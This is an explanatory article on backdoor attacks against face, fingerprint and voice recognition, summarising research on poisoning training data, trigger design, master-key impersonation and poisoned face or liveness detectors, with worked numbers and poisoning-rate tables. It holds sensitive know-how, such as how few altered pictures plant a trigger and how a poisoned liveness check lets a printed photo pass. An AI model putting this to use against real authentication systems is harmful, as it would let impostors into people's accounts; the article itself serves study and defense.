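# Backdoor Attacks on Face, Fingerprint and Voice Recognition

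## How biometric recognition works and what a backdoor in it is

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour, such as their faces, fingerprints, voices, irises, gait or typing rhythm. Most current face and voice systems, and some fingerprint systems, use neural networks, which are programs that learn from large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can influence the examples or the training can therefore influence whom the system lets in.

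A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in such a network while it is being built. The network works normally until a chosen trigger (a pattern, an object or a sound) or a chosen person appears, then accepts or rejects the wrong people. Researchers have studied backdoors at length in face recognition and fairly well in voice recognition, but they have published very little on fingerprints, so a claim about "biometrics" in general often rests on evidence from faces alone.

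### From the sensor to a decision

Suppose Ana opens an account with a bank that recognises its customers by face. She first enrols by taking a picture of herself with her phone, which gives the bank a reference sample. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of complete face recognition systems, describes the next steps. A face detector finds the face in the picture and marks landmarks such as the eyes. An alignment step then uses plain geometry to rotate and scale the face so that the eyes are always in the same place. A liveness detector checks whether the picture shows a live person or a fake, such as a printed photograph or a replayed video. Finally, a feature extractor turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in the systems that Le Roux and colleagues built), which the bank stores as Ana's template.

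When Ana logs in a month later, the same chain turns a new picture into a new embedding, and a matcher calculates how close it is to the template. If the two are close enough, the bank accepts her. The numbers in an embedding have no meaning individually. The extractor was trained to place embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart.

In this design, the detector, the liveness detector and the extractor are separate neural networks, and any of them can carry a backdoor. Operators commonly get the data for these networks from third parties or have third parties train them.

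A voice system follows the same steps as a face system, but starts with a microphone. It removes silence instead of background, and its liveness detector checks for replayed or synthetic speech. A network then turns the recording into an embedding, which is compared as before. Among fingerprint systems, only the learned ones, in which a network produces an embedding, follow all these steps. A conventional fingerprint matcher uses fixed rules to compare the positions of minutiae, the points where the ridges of a finger end or fork. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a minutiae template on an identity card among its examples of stored references, along with a facial image on a passport and a statistical model of a speaker's voice.

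### A worked example in two dimensions

Two numbers per embedding are enough to show how the comparison works. Let Ana's template be (0.8, 0.6). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows from the origin:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| · |b|)

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at a right angle. All the arrows here have length 1, so the denominator drops out. The bank also needs a match threshold, the similarity above which it declares that two embeddings come from the same person. Let it be 0.90. The bank then receives four attempts to log in as Ana, two of them from Ana herself on different days:

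| Sample at login | Embedding | Similarity to Ana's template | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, good light | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | accept |
| Ana, poor light | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | reject |
| Ben | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 | reject |
| Carla | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | accept |

Two of the decisions are wrong. The bank refused the real Ana in poor light, which is a false rejection, and accepted Carla, which is a false acceptance. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine users' attempts that the system refuses, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that it accepts. Both rates are one in two here, far too high for practical use, but real systems face the same trade-off. A threshold of 0.95 would keep Carla out. A threshold just below 0.80 would admit Ana in poor light, but it would also admit Ben. No threshold can separate the two because they have the same score,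 so the system would need a better picture or a better extractor to tell them apart.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, at a single fixed threshold, and recommend a false rejection rate below 5%. (NIST calls these the false match rate and false non-match rate.) The one in 10,000 refers to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face without trying to imitate the user. NIST notes that the figure does not account for anyone who actively tries to impersonate a user, and gives this as one of its reasons for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, something the user possesses. The guidelines do not allow voice comparison at all.

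### People the model has never seen

The bank's extractor was not trained on photographs of Ana, and the bank did not retrain anything when she joined. This is open-set recognition, in which the system compares people who were not in the model's training data. In closed-set recognition, the model matches each input to one of the people known at training time. It has, in effect, one output per name, so adding an employee means training again.

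An attacker can make a closed-set model output a chosen name. For example, planted training examples can train the model to label anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as "Ana", which is still one of its outputs at the time of the attack. An open-set extractor no longer outputs the training names once it is deployed, and its users, some of whom enrol only later, were not in its training data. The attacker therefore has to change where the extractor places inputs in the embedding space.

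Most earlier backdoors in face recognition were closed-set, a setting Le Roux and colleagues consider unrealistic, so their high success rates are weak evidence of how well an attack would work at a bank or a border gate. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) believed their backdoor was the first designed for open-set face verification. To keep the people used for training and testing separate, they removed 564 people from the training set who also appeared in the two test sets, which left 8,077 identities for training.

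### The two conditions that define a backdoor

Write d(x, y) for the decision of an honest system on two samples, "yes" if their similarity reaches the threshold and "no" otherwise, and d′(x, y) for the decision of the same system with a backdoored model inside. The first condition is that on ordinary samples the two make errors equally often:

FAR(d′) ≈ FAR(d) and FRR(d′) ≈ FRR(d)

where FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The second concerns the pairs of samples (x\*, y\*) that the attacker has chosen, and the wrong answer t that the attacker wants for them:

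P[d′(x\*, y\*) = t] ≫ P[d(x\*, y\*) = t]

The left-hand side is the attack success rate, the share of attempts with the trigger or the target person that produce the attacker's result. The right-hand side is the rate at which a model without a backdoor gives the same wrong answer. If the two rates are equal, the attacker may well have found a weakness, but nobody has planted a backdoor.

The chosen pairs depend on the backdoor. An all-to-one backdoor makes everyone who carries the trigger match one another. In the two-dimensional example, the backdoored extractor might map every face with a certain trigger to a point near (−0.6, 0.8). An accomplice enrols wearing the trigger and gets (−0.6, 0.8) as a template. The attacker later wears the same trigger, gets (−0.8, 0.6), and scores 0.96 against the accomplice's template. Ana notices nothing, because the similarity between her template and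 the accomplice's is exactly 0. Both samples have to carry the trigger, so the attack needs an accomplice who can enrol while wearing it, but one accomplice is enough to let in any number of other people who wear it.

A universal impersonation backdoor lets the attacker match any enrolled person without an accomplice. Guo and colleagues planted one that is triggered by the attacker's own face. The system accepts that face as a match for any enrolled person's template and otherwise works normally. Because the camera takes a new picture at each attempt, the backdoor has to respond to the attacker's face across different pictures.

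The example also suggests why this second kind should be harder to achieve against a plain cosine matcher. A threshold of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Ana's template and the accomplice's are 90 degrees apart, so no single point can match both, let alone the templates of a whole customer base spread around the circle. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the obstacle is similar, and Le Roux and colleagues found universal impersonation far harder to achieve than the all-to-one kind. The system that Guo and colleagues attacked used further learned layers instead of a fixed cosine rule. These layers took the difference between the two lists of features and output the probability that the faces belonged to one person, and poisoned training can alter them too.

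### Attacks that need no backdoor

In a presentation attack, someone tries to interfere with the system by presenting a fake to its sensor, such as a printed photograph, a mask, a moulded finger or a recording played into the microphone. The model itself may have no backdoor. The liveness detector is meant to catch such fakes.

An adversarial example is an input altered to cause an error in a model that has not been tampered with. The attacker uses knowledge of the model, or many queries to it, to find a pattern that pushes an embedding across the threshold. This exploits a weakness that ordinary training produced. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness and can choose a convenient trigger for it.

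The third term, injection, causes the most confusion because it has two meanings. Papers on backdoors, including those of Guo and Le Roux, regularly use "injecting" a backdoor to mean planting it in a model. The biometrics industry uses "injection attack" for an attack on the input data. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a technical specification from the European Committee for Standardization, defines a biometric data injection attack as replacing the sample from the capture device with another one before feature extraction. The attacker feeds fake data into a running system and does not change the model.

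Carta's conference slides, *Injection attack* (2025), list the usual methods: virtual cameras (software that an app treats as a real camera), video capture cards, emulated phones and the interception of images on their way through the system. Attackers can inject a replayed video, a face swap or a wholly synthetic face. Injection appeals to them because good liveness detectors easily spot a screen held up to the lens, and an injected stream contains no screen. Faces are the main target so far, but Carta considers voice recognition exposed too, along with fingerprint systems that photograph the finger with an ordinary camera. Carta edited CEN/TS 18099 and runs CLR Labs, a laboratory that tests products against it, so he has both expert knowledge of the threat and a commercial interest in it.

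The definition of "injection attack" is not yet settled. NIST's is broad enough to include a forged image of an identity document. According to Chris Allgrove of the testing firm Ingenium, whose talk is reported in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, the attack can occur anywhere between the sensor and the comparison component, a wider range than CEN's definition covers. Biometric Update's *Paravision proposes Kantara discussion group on biometric injection attacks* covers a proposal for an industry discussion group, which includes the complaint that there is "no shared way of talking about injection attacks".

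Laboratories already certify products against the standard CEN/TS 18099. CLR Labs awarded the identity firm Veridas the high level after tests with deepfakes and artificially generated videos, according to Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*. An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft on the project page for ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication, while Allgrove, speaking in 2026, expected the standard to need almost two more years to mature. Both documents cover only the substitution of data on its way from the sensor, so a certificate of this kind is evidence that a product resists fake video but does not show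 whether its model has a backdoor.

### Three cases

In an injection attack, a fraudster uses a virtual camera to send a deepfake of Ana to the bank's model, which has no backdoor. The model works as intended when it finds that the face looks like Ana's, so the defense is to secure the channel that delivers the image. NIST recommends that operators check the integrity of the sensor and the device behind it. These checks would not protect against a backdoor in the model. The two attacks can also be combined. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker who could feed digital images straight to the model would need a much simpler backdoor, one that responds to one or a few specific pictures instead of every new photograph of a face.

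Next, someone wears glasses with a printed pattern in front of a model with no backdoor, and the model identifies the wearer as Ana. Sharif and others did this in 2016 with a pattern optimised against the target model, according to Guo and colleagues. The glasses are an adversarial example. They are also a presentation attack under NIST's definition, since the wearer presents them to the camera to interfere with the system. They can be both because "presentation attack" describes where the deception enters the system, while "adversarial example" describes why it works.

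An attacker can also poison a model's training data so that the model learns to associate the same glasses with a match. The glasses are a backdoor trigger if the poisoned model accepts their wearer but an unpoisoned model would not. If they already fool an unpoisoned model as often, they are not a backdoor trigger, because the poisoning has added nothing. An experimenter who claims a backdoor therefore has to report how an unpoisoned model responds to the same trigger.

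Le Roux and colleagues include a case close to the line between backdoors and adversarial examples. An accomplice enrols wearing a mask whose pattern makes an extractor with no backdoor produce much the same embedding for anyone who wears it, so other people wearing the mask then match the accomplice. This is an adversarial example, used at both enrolment and login, because the attackers leave the model untouched. To a guard at the door, it would look identical to an all-to-one backdoor.

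### Where an attacker can act

There are five points at which an attacker can interfere before the false match takes place:

- Training data: the attacker plants false or altered examples and leaves the training itself to others.
- Training procedure: the attacker runs the training, as an outside contractor may, and can also change what it rewards.
- Finished weights: the attacker alters the numbers that make up a model after its training has ended.
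- Enrolment: an accomplice records a reference sample while carrying the trigger.
- Template updates: the attacker gets a false sample into the data from which a system refreshes its stored templates.

The first three change the model, while the other two change only what the system has on file and so are not, on their own, backdoors in the sense above. An all-to-one backdoor is useless without the fourth, however. The fifth arises because systems adapt as people age, and NIST allows an operator to update a template with samples from later logins. The small example shows the risk. Carla's false acceptance put her at (0.96, 0.28). If the bank averages that sample into Ana's template, the template moves to (0.88, 0.44), and Carla's similarity to it rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The similarity of Ana's own picture in good light falls from 0.96 to 0.89, so at a threshold of 0.90 the bank now refuses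 her.

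## Poisoning the training data of face recognition

Poisoning the training data requires the least access of the three ways to change a model. The attacker alters or adds some pictures, and the people who train the model then build in the backdoor without noticing.

### How altered pictures become a backdoor

A face recognition network learns from pictures labeled with the names of the people in them. For each picture, the network produces a score for every name, and a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the right answer. The training program then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole data set many times. Any feature that helps predict the name reduces the loss, whether it is the shape of a nose or something unrelated to the face.

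Suppose an attacker takes pictures of several hundred people, adds the same small coloured square to each, and labels them all "Erik", after one of the people in the training set. The faces belong to different people, so the network can only predict this label from the square, which is on all of these pictures and no others. It therefore reduces its loss by learning that the square means Erik. Pictures without the square are unchanged, so the network learns those faces as usual.

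Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two parts:

Σᵢ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ loss(x′ⱼ, t)

The first part covers the ordinary pictures xᵢ with their correct names yᵢ, and the second covers the altered pictures x′ⱼ with the attacker's chosen name t. The training program treats both alike. When Wenger and colleagues varied the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights), their network learned the trigger at the same rates at which it learned the ordinary faces. When Le Roux and colleagues trained extractors from scratch on poisoned data, faces with the trigger typically began to match sooner than ordinary faces did, probably because a simple pattern is easier to learn than a face.

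Le Roux and colleagues describe the alteration itself with one formula for the picture and one for the label:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊗ x + α · M ⊗ T + (1 − α) · M ⊗ x

y′ = A(y)

Here x is the original picture and T is the trigger. M is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks where the trigger goes, and ⊗ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The number α sets how opaque the trigger is, and A is whatever the attacker does to the label y. For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 200 and the trigger pixel over it has brightness 50. Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays at 200. Where the mask is 1 and α is 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 200 = 155. At α = 1 the trigger covers it completely, so its value is 50. A mask with ones in one corner gives a patch, and a mask of ones everywhere gives a diffuse trigger, such as a faint wave pattern over the whole face.

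The poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that the attacker has altered in this way. In a training set of one million pictures, a rate of 5% means 50,000 altered pictures, and 0.05% means 500. The same rate can require much more work in a larger data set, so the number of altered pictures matters as much as the percentage.

### False labels and correct labels

Labelling pictures of strangers as Erik is poison-label poisoning. It ties the trigger directly to his name, but anyone who compares the pictures with their labels can see that the labels are wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the square only to genuine pictures of Erik, so every label is correct and a reviewer would have to notice the square to detect the attack.

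The second method should work less well because Erik's own face already predicts his name. The square therefore adds little information, and the network can reduce its loss without relying on it. The results on face extractors below match this prediction for most triggers.

### Sunglasses, stickers and earrings

Early experiments used closed-set models. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker, such as a dishonest member of a data collection team, who can add only a few pictures to the training data and knows neither the rest of that data nor the model. Their data set had about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network gave the target's name a probability above 0.85.

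The attack needed more poisoned pictures when the trigger was more general. Five were enough when the trigger was one particular photograph, with slight random noise to imitate differences between cameras. For triggers that work on anyone's face, 57 poisoned pictures with digitally added purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%, and 115 with a pattern blended over the whole picture gave more than 80%. The trigger could also be much fainter in the training data than during the attack. With 57 poisoned pictures showing the sunglasses at 20% opacity, the success rate was still over 90% when the test pictures showed them at full strength.

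The average person in the data set had roughly 470 pictures, so for an average target the 57 poisoned ones would make up about a ninth of all the pictures with that name. That probably helps to explain why 57 were enough, though they are only about 0.01% of the data set.

Chen and colleagues also planted a backdoor that responded to ordinary reading glasses worn in front of a camera. Different people could use the same pair, whereas the adversarial glasses of Sharif and others have to be made for each wearer. The figures of 57 pictures and 90% come from the digital sunglasses, not the real glasses. Wenger and colleagues describe the earlier results with real glasses as mixed and note that they came from a small set of images.

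To test real objects as triggers, Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven widely available objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs, 2,670 of them with a trigger. They adapted three existing face recognition networks to recognise the volunteers, and repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target.

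At a poisoning rate of 25%, attacks using six of the seven objects had average success rates between 81% and 100%, depending on the network. Models without a backdoor labelled about 10% of the same pictures as the target, as expected by chance with ten possible names. A rate of 25% is far higher than 0.01%, but the data set was small. It had about 430 ordinary training photographs, so a 25% rate required only about 140 poisoned ones, which is of the same order as the number Chen used.

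Earrings were the exception, with success rates of only 58% and 69% on two of the networks. The rate reached 85% on the third, but that network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 63%, so the attack failed the condition that a backdoored model must otherwise work normally. Raising the poisoning rate to 40% did not help much, as the attack's success rate on one of the networks reached only 80% and accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped to 75%. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the position of earrings. Face networks respond strongly to the centre of the face and weakly to its edge, where earrings hang, which makes it hard for an object there to become a trigger.

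Wenger and colleagues also found that models poisoned with digitally added pictures of the objects responded when somebody wore the real object. An attacker therefore does not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger to poison the data.

### When the trigger looks different at the door

In a real attack the trigger never looks quite the same as in training, since the attacker may hold it at an angle or cover a corner with a thumb. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, measured how much this matters. They took an existing backdoored model that recognised 2,622 people and whose trigger was a square pattern, then changed the square in various ways before adding it to the pictures. With the square unchanged, the attack's success rate was 89% on people the model was trained to recognise and close to 100% on 1,000 others.

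Moving the square and covering part of it lowered the success rate most, although shifting it towards the centre of the picture raised the rate, as did more contrast or opacity. Making the square smaller lowered the rate much more than making it larger, and changes in sharpness had little effect. Every change that brought the rate below 50% was large enough for a person to see, so the backdoor still worked after small errors but not when the square was used carelessly. Eight volunteers then held printed versions of the square in front of a webcam. The success rates were similar to those for digital squares in the same positions, although the network was usually less confident.

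In the study, the backdoor worked best when the square did not touch the face at all, but this need not contradict the explanation for the earrings. The pictures in that group tended to show small faces, which the original model had already recognised less accurately, and poisoning had pushed the model's uncertain cases towards the target's name. An age-estimation network that Pasquini and Böhme tested shows the same effect more strongly. The backdoor's success rate was just under 85% with the trigger intact and above 40% with it removed, so roughly half of the apparent success did not depend on the trigger. Both models came from the same earlier group and were poisoned by the same method, which limits how far these findings generalise.

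### Why these results left the open-set case unsettled

In all these experiments, an attack succeeded if the trigger made the network output the target's name. An open-set extractor no longer outputs names, because the operator removes the part of the network that scores them and keeps only the embedding. Whether a backdoor survives this removal depends on where in the network it is.

Removing the final layer would probably have removed the backdoor in some of the closed-set experiments. Chen and colleagues trained only the final layer of one of their two networks, VGG-Face, on poisoned data, so the layers below it were unchanged. Wenger and colleagues likewise changed only the last two layers of their networks. Chen and colleagues trained their other network, DeepID, from scratch on poisoned data, so the backdoor may have affected earlier layers too, but they measured only the names the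 network produced. A success rate of over 90% for a name is therefore weak evidence about whether two strangers wearing the same sunglasses would get similar embeddings.

### The master key

Guo and colleagues used a Siamese network for the open-set problem. It consists of two identical copies of one network and two learned layers that compare their results. Each copy turns one picture into a list of 1,792 numbers, and the system declares a match if the comparison layers output a probability above 0.5. The network trains on pairs of pictures labeled "same" or "different" and does not output names.

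To poison it, Guo and colleagues picked a share of the training pairs at random, replaced one picture in each with a photograph of the attacker, and labelled the pair "same". The attacker's face thus became the feature that predicts a match with anyone. Three of the authors played the attacker in turn. Each supplied ten photographs for training and three others for testing, taken with different cameras, lighting and poses. The tests compared these three photographs with one picture of each of 5,749 people whom the network had never seen:

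| Poisoned pairs | Success with one attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% |
| 3% | 85–98% | 99% |

The lowest figures at 1% and 3% come from a side-view photograph of one attacker. Most of that attacker's training photographs were frontal, and Guo and colleagues expected more varied photographs to improve the result. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed between 93.1% and 94.4%, compared with 94.5% without poisoning.

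These results are strong, with two qualifications. First, the attacker controls the whole training process. Someone who can only add labelled photographs to a collection could not label two different people as "same", because the trainer forms the pairs from the names. The training set had more than 20 million pairs, so even 1% means over 200,000 false pairs, although ten photographs of the attacker are enough to make them. Second, even without poisoning, the system accepted the attackers as 0.6% to 1.8% of the enrolled people, at least fifty times the rate of one in 10,000 that NIST allows. How the backdoor would perform at a stricter threshold is unknown.

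### Training with a margin

Most current face systems compare embeddings by a fixed rule such as cosine similarity, and their developers train the extractor with a large-margin loss. For training, they add a temporary final layer to the extractor, which holds one vector for each person in the training set. The score for each person is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and that person's vector. Training reduces the embedding's angle to the correct person's vector and increases its angle to the others.

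The margin is meant to make this harder. Suppose a picture of Erik lies 40 degrees from his arrow and 50 degrees from Fay's. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.64, so Erik scores higher and an ordinary loss would be fairly small. A loss with an angular margin of 15 degrees adds that margin to Erik's angle, making it 55 degrees and lowering his cosine to 0.57. Fay now scores higher, and training keeps pulling the picture towards Erik's arrow. If the two arrows are at a right angle and the picture lies between them, it has to come within 37.5 degrees of Erik's arrow before he scores higher again.

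Three common versions differ in where they put the penalty. SphereFace multiplies the angle by a factor, ArcFace adds to the angle, and CosFace subtracts from the cosine. All three produce tight clusters with wide gaps between people. This remains useful after the operator discards the arrows, because new people also form tight clusters.

Training treats poison-label pictures the same way. If the attacker has labelled pictures of hundreds of people with the square as Erik, training pulls all of their embeddings towards Erik's arrow, and the margin packs them closely together. The square is all that these pictures share, so the extractor has to learn to send anything with a square in that direction, and it still does so once the arrows are gone. If two customers who enrolled years later hold up the same square, their embeddings will land next to each other, which is an all-to-one backdoor.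 The backdoor works even if Erik is not a customer anywhere.

### All-to-one backdoors from data alone

Le Roux and colleagues tested whether this works in practice. They credit Voth and others (2025) with the only earlier all-to-one backdoor in large-margin extractors, which required the attacker to change the loss as well as the data. Le Roux and colleagues changed only the data. They trained five well-known extractor designs normally, then continued training them on poisoned data. The triggers were a random 15-by-15-pixel patch on a 112-by-112-pixel face, a wave pattern over the whole face at 30% opacity and, for one extractor, a mask with a printed pattern.

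With changed labels and a poisoning rate of 5%, different people with the same trigger matched one another in 100% of cases, across all five extractors, every trigger and seven standard face test sets. Poisoning did not consistently worsen ordinary performance. With the patch as trigger and a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000, the false rejection rate rose from 15.3% to 20.1% on MobileFaceNet, fell from 30.7% to 26.3% on GhostFaceNetV2, and barely changed on ResNet50.

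Clean-label poisoning at 30% was much weaker. One extractor, IRSE50, failed to learn ordinary faces in one of these runs, so its results are hard to interpret. On the other four, the patch never exceeded 8%, and the wave pattern ranged from 6% to 84% depending on the extractor and the test faces. The mask reached 100%, but Le Roux and colleagues tried it only on MobileFaceNet.

Le Roux and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, but their clean-label method alters pictures of a single person, who cannot account for 30% of a set with thousands of people in it. The 30% figure presumably refers to that person's pictures. If so, the clean-label attacks used far fewer altered pictures than the poison-label ones, which may explain part of the difference in success.

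A more serious question is how much of the success came from the poisoning. For the extractors on their own, Le Roux and colleagues do not report how an unpoisoned model responds to the same triggers. Their tests of complete systems do allow a rough comparison. These are the rates at which MobileFaceNet matched different people with the same trigger:

| Trigger | No poisoning | Correct labels | Changed labels |
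|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.9% | 4.1% | 97.8% |
| Wave pattern | 89.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Mask | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.9% |

The unpoisoned figures come from runs with somewhat different pictures and versions of the triggers, so only large differences from the poisoned figures are informative. The 2.9% for a patch that no one had trained into the model also suggests that the match threshold was lenient. The mask already fools an unpoisoned extractor, which makes it an adversarial example, so its 100% under clean-label poisoning is no evidence of a backdoor. The wave pattern does nearly as well without poisoning on this extractor, but on ResNet50, poisoning with changed labels raised its rate from 65% to 96%. The patch with changed labels gives the clearest evidence that data poisoning alone can plant an all-to-one backdoor, since its rate rose from almost zero to almost 100%.

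### How few pictures are enough

Le Roux and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for the patch with changed labels, on MobileFaceNet only. Training handles pictures in batches, here of 1,024 at a time, and changes the weights after each batch. The second and third columns below are simple multiplication:

| Poisoning rate | Altered pictures per million | Average per batch | Success rate across the test sets |
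|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 51 | 100% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 96–99% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 0.5 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack works almost perfectly when every second batch contains an altered picture, but fails when only every tenth does. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the extractor forgets the trigger during long gaps between altered pictures. If they are right, the limit depends on the batch size and training schedule as well as the poisoning rate, so 0.05% cannot be relied on as the boundary for other systems. The slightly lower success at 0.1% than at 0.05% is probably chance, since each row appears to come from a single trained model.

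The closed-set backdoor of Chen and colleagues succeeded at a poisoning rate of about 0.01%, the same rate at which this open-set backdoor failed. The two experiments used different triggers, networks and data, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the open-set design. It is still a reason not to assume that poisoning rates from closed-set experiments apply to extractors.

### Why universal impersonation is harder

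Le Roux and colleagues also tried to make a face with the trigger match people who had enrolled normally, without an accomplice. In the poison-label version they added the trigger to random pictures and shuffled their names, so that the trigger went with everybody's name. In the other version they left the names alone and added a term to the loss:

L = L_face + λ · (average distance between ordinary and triggered embeddings)

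L_face is the usual loss, and λ sets the weight of the new term, which pulls faces with the trigger towards everyone else's. The attack uses correct labels, but it requires control of the training, so an attacker who can only alter data could not use it.

Neither version exceeded 15.2%, and many runs produced no matches. The best results tended to come from extractors that had learned ordinary faces poorly.

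Much of this comes from the obstacle in the two-dimensional example, where a single embedding has to match everyone's template under a fixed cosine rule. Adding dimensions does not remove it. If the templates of n people are at right angles to one another, the best single embedding is equally close to all of them, with a similarity of 1/√n to each. That is 0.5 for four people and 0.1 for a hundred, so at a threshold of 0.5, one embedding can match at most four such people. Real templates are not exactly at right angles, but a good extractor, trained with a large-margin loss, keeps strangers far apart. An attacker could avoid the limit by training the extractor to place everyone closer together, but then ordinary impostors would match too and the model would no longer work normally. An all-to-one backdoor avoids this obstacle because the trigger also determines where the accomplice's template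 lies.

Shuffling the names accidentally produced an all-to-one backdoor. On the four extractors that trained properly, people with the patch matched one another in 100% of cases but matched almost nobody else. A plausible reason is that when the trigger appears equally often with every name, the extractor minimizes its training loss by sending all triggered faces to one spot far from everyone's arrow. The effect was fragile, since the same patch on MobileFaceNet produced matches in only 2.4% of cases in the tests of complete systems.

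Guo and colleagues reached 98%, while Le Roux and colleagues got no higher than 15.2%. Neither paper explains the gap, but the most likely reason is the comparison step. Guo and colleagues froze the two copies of the network that turn faces into numbers and trained only the layers that compare them, so their backdoor lies entirely in the comparison. The first of those layers alone has more than seven million adjustable weights, and training can set them to report a match for the kind of difference that the attacker's face produces, whatever the other person's features are. A fixed comparison such as a cosine rule has no weights to train. If this explanation is right, the master key threatens systems with a learned comparison, but its success there is little evidence of a threat to the many systems that use a fixed one.

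Other differences may contribute. The master key responds to one person's face, while Le Roux and colleagues needed a pattern that worked on anybody. The Siamese system was also less accurate to begin with. It judged 94.5% of pairs correctly on a standard test set, compared with 98.9% to 99.8% for the extractors Le Roux and colleagues used, and a system that separates people less sharply may leave more room for false matches. Neither group ran the experiment that would separate these causes, which is to poison only the learned comparison layers placed on top of a large-margin extractor.

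## Backdoors in the liveness check and the rest of the face recognition system

In a face recognition system, a trigger has to get through face detection, alignment and the liveness check before it reaches the extractor. Each step can damage the trigger, and the liveness detector may reject anyone who carries it. The face detector and the liveness detector can also carry a backdoor, so the attacker does not have to poison the extractor.

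Le Roux and colleagues built complete systems to see the net result of these effects. They combined two face detectors, two liveness detectors and five extractors into 20 pipelines, and ran 15 attack scenarios, each with a backdoor in at most one model. They call this the first system-level study of backdoors in face recognition.

### What each poisoned model does wrong

A face detector learns from pictures in which someone has marked a box around each face and the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. An attacker who poisons the detector alters both the pictures and these marks. In a face generation attack, the attacker adds a trigger to a picture and marks it as a face. The trained detector then detects a face wherever the trigger appears, and the rest of the system crops, checks and compares the trigger. Two people who hold up the same trigger match because the system compares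 two copies of it instead of their faces.

In a landmark shift attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a real face and rotates the marked landmarks by 30 degrees. The trained detector still finds the face but puts the eyes and mouth in the wrong places. The alignment step relies on those positions, so it tilts an upright face. The liveness detector and the extractor then receive a kind of image that was not in their training data.

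Le Roux and colleagues altered 5% or 10% of the training pictures for these attacks. Fifteen of the 16 poisoned detectors learned the backdoor, with success rates between 77% and 99.6%, and they found ordinary faces about as well as unpoisoned detectors did.

To poison a liveness detector, the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of fakes and labels them "live". With 10% of the pictures altered, both liveness detectors, tested alone, accepted at least 99.9% of fakes with the trigger. Their error rates on ordinary pictures stayed between 2.0% and 5.5%, compared with 2.8% and 4.5% without poisoning. A fraudster could then hold up a printed photograph of Ana with the trigger on it. The liveness detector would accept the photograph, and an extractor without a backdoor would recognise Ana, so the fraudster would not need an accomplice.

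A poisoned extractor, as in the previous section, makes different people with the same trigger match one another.

### The survival rate

To measure whether a trigger gets through the whole chain, Le Roux and colleagues multiply three numbers:

survival rate = detection precision × liveness acceptance × match acceptance

The liveness figure covers only faces that the detector found, and the match figure covers only pairs of different people whose pictures passed both earlier stages. Take the small patch from the previous section, with a poisoned MobileFaceNet extractor. The detector's precision on faces with the patch was 99.0%, the liveness detector accepted 20.5% of them, and the extractor matched 97.8% of the remaining pairs:

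0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 0.198

The backdoor works almost every time a picture reaches the extractor, but only about a fifth of the pictures get that far.

The formula counts detection and liveness once, as if the accomplice's template were already on file. If enrolment includes the same checks and each person gets one try, both pictures must pass, and the rate falls to about 4%. An accomplice can often try again, so the rate in practice is probably between 4% and the formula's result.

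These are the results for one pipeline, with MobileNetV1 as detector, AENet as liveness detector and MobileFaceNet as extractor:

| Poisoned model | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Wave pattern | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, generated face | Wave pattern | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
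| Detector, generated face | Patch | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% |
| Liveness detector | Wave pattern | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness detector | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness detector | Patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Liveness detector | Optimised pattern | 99.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Extractor | Wave pattern | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
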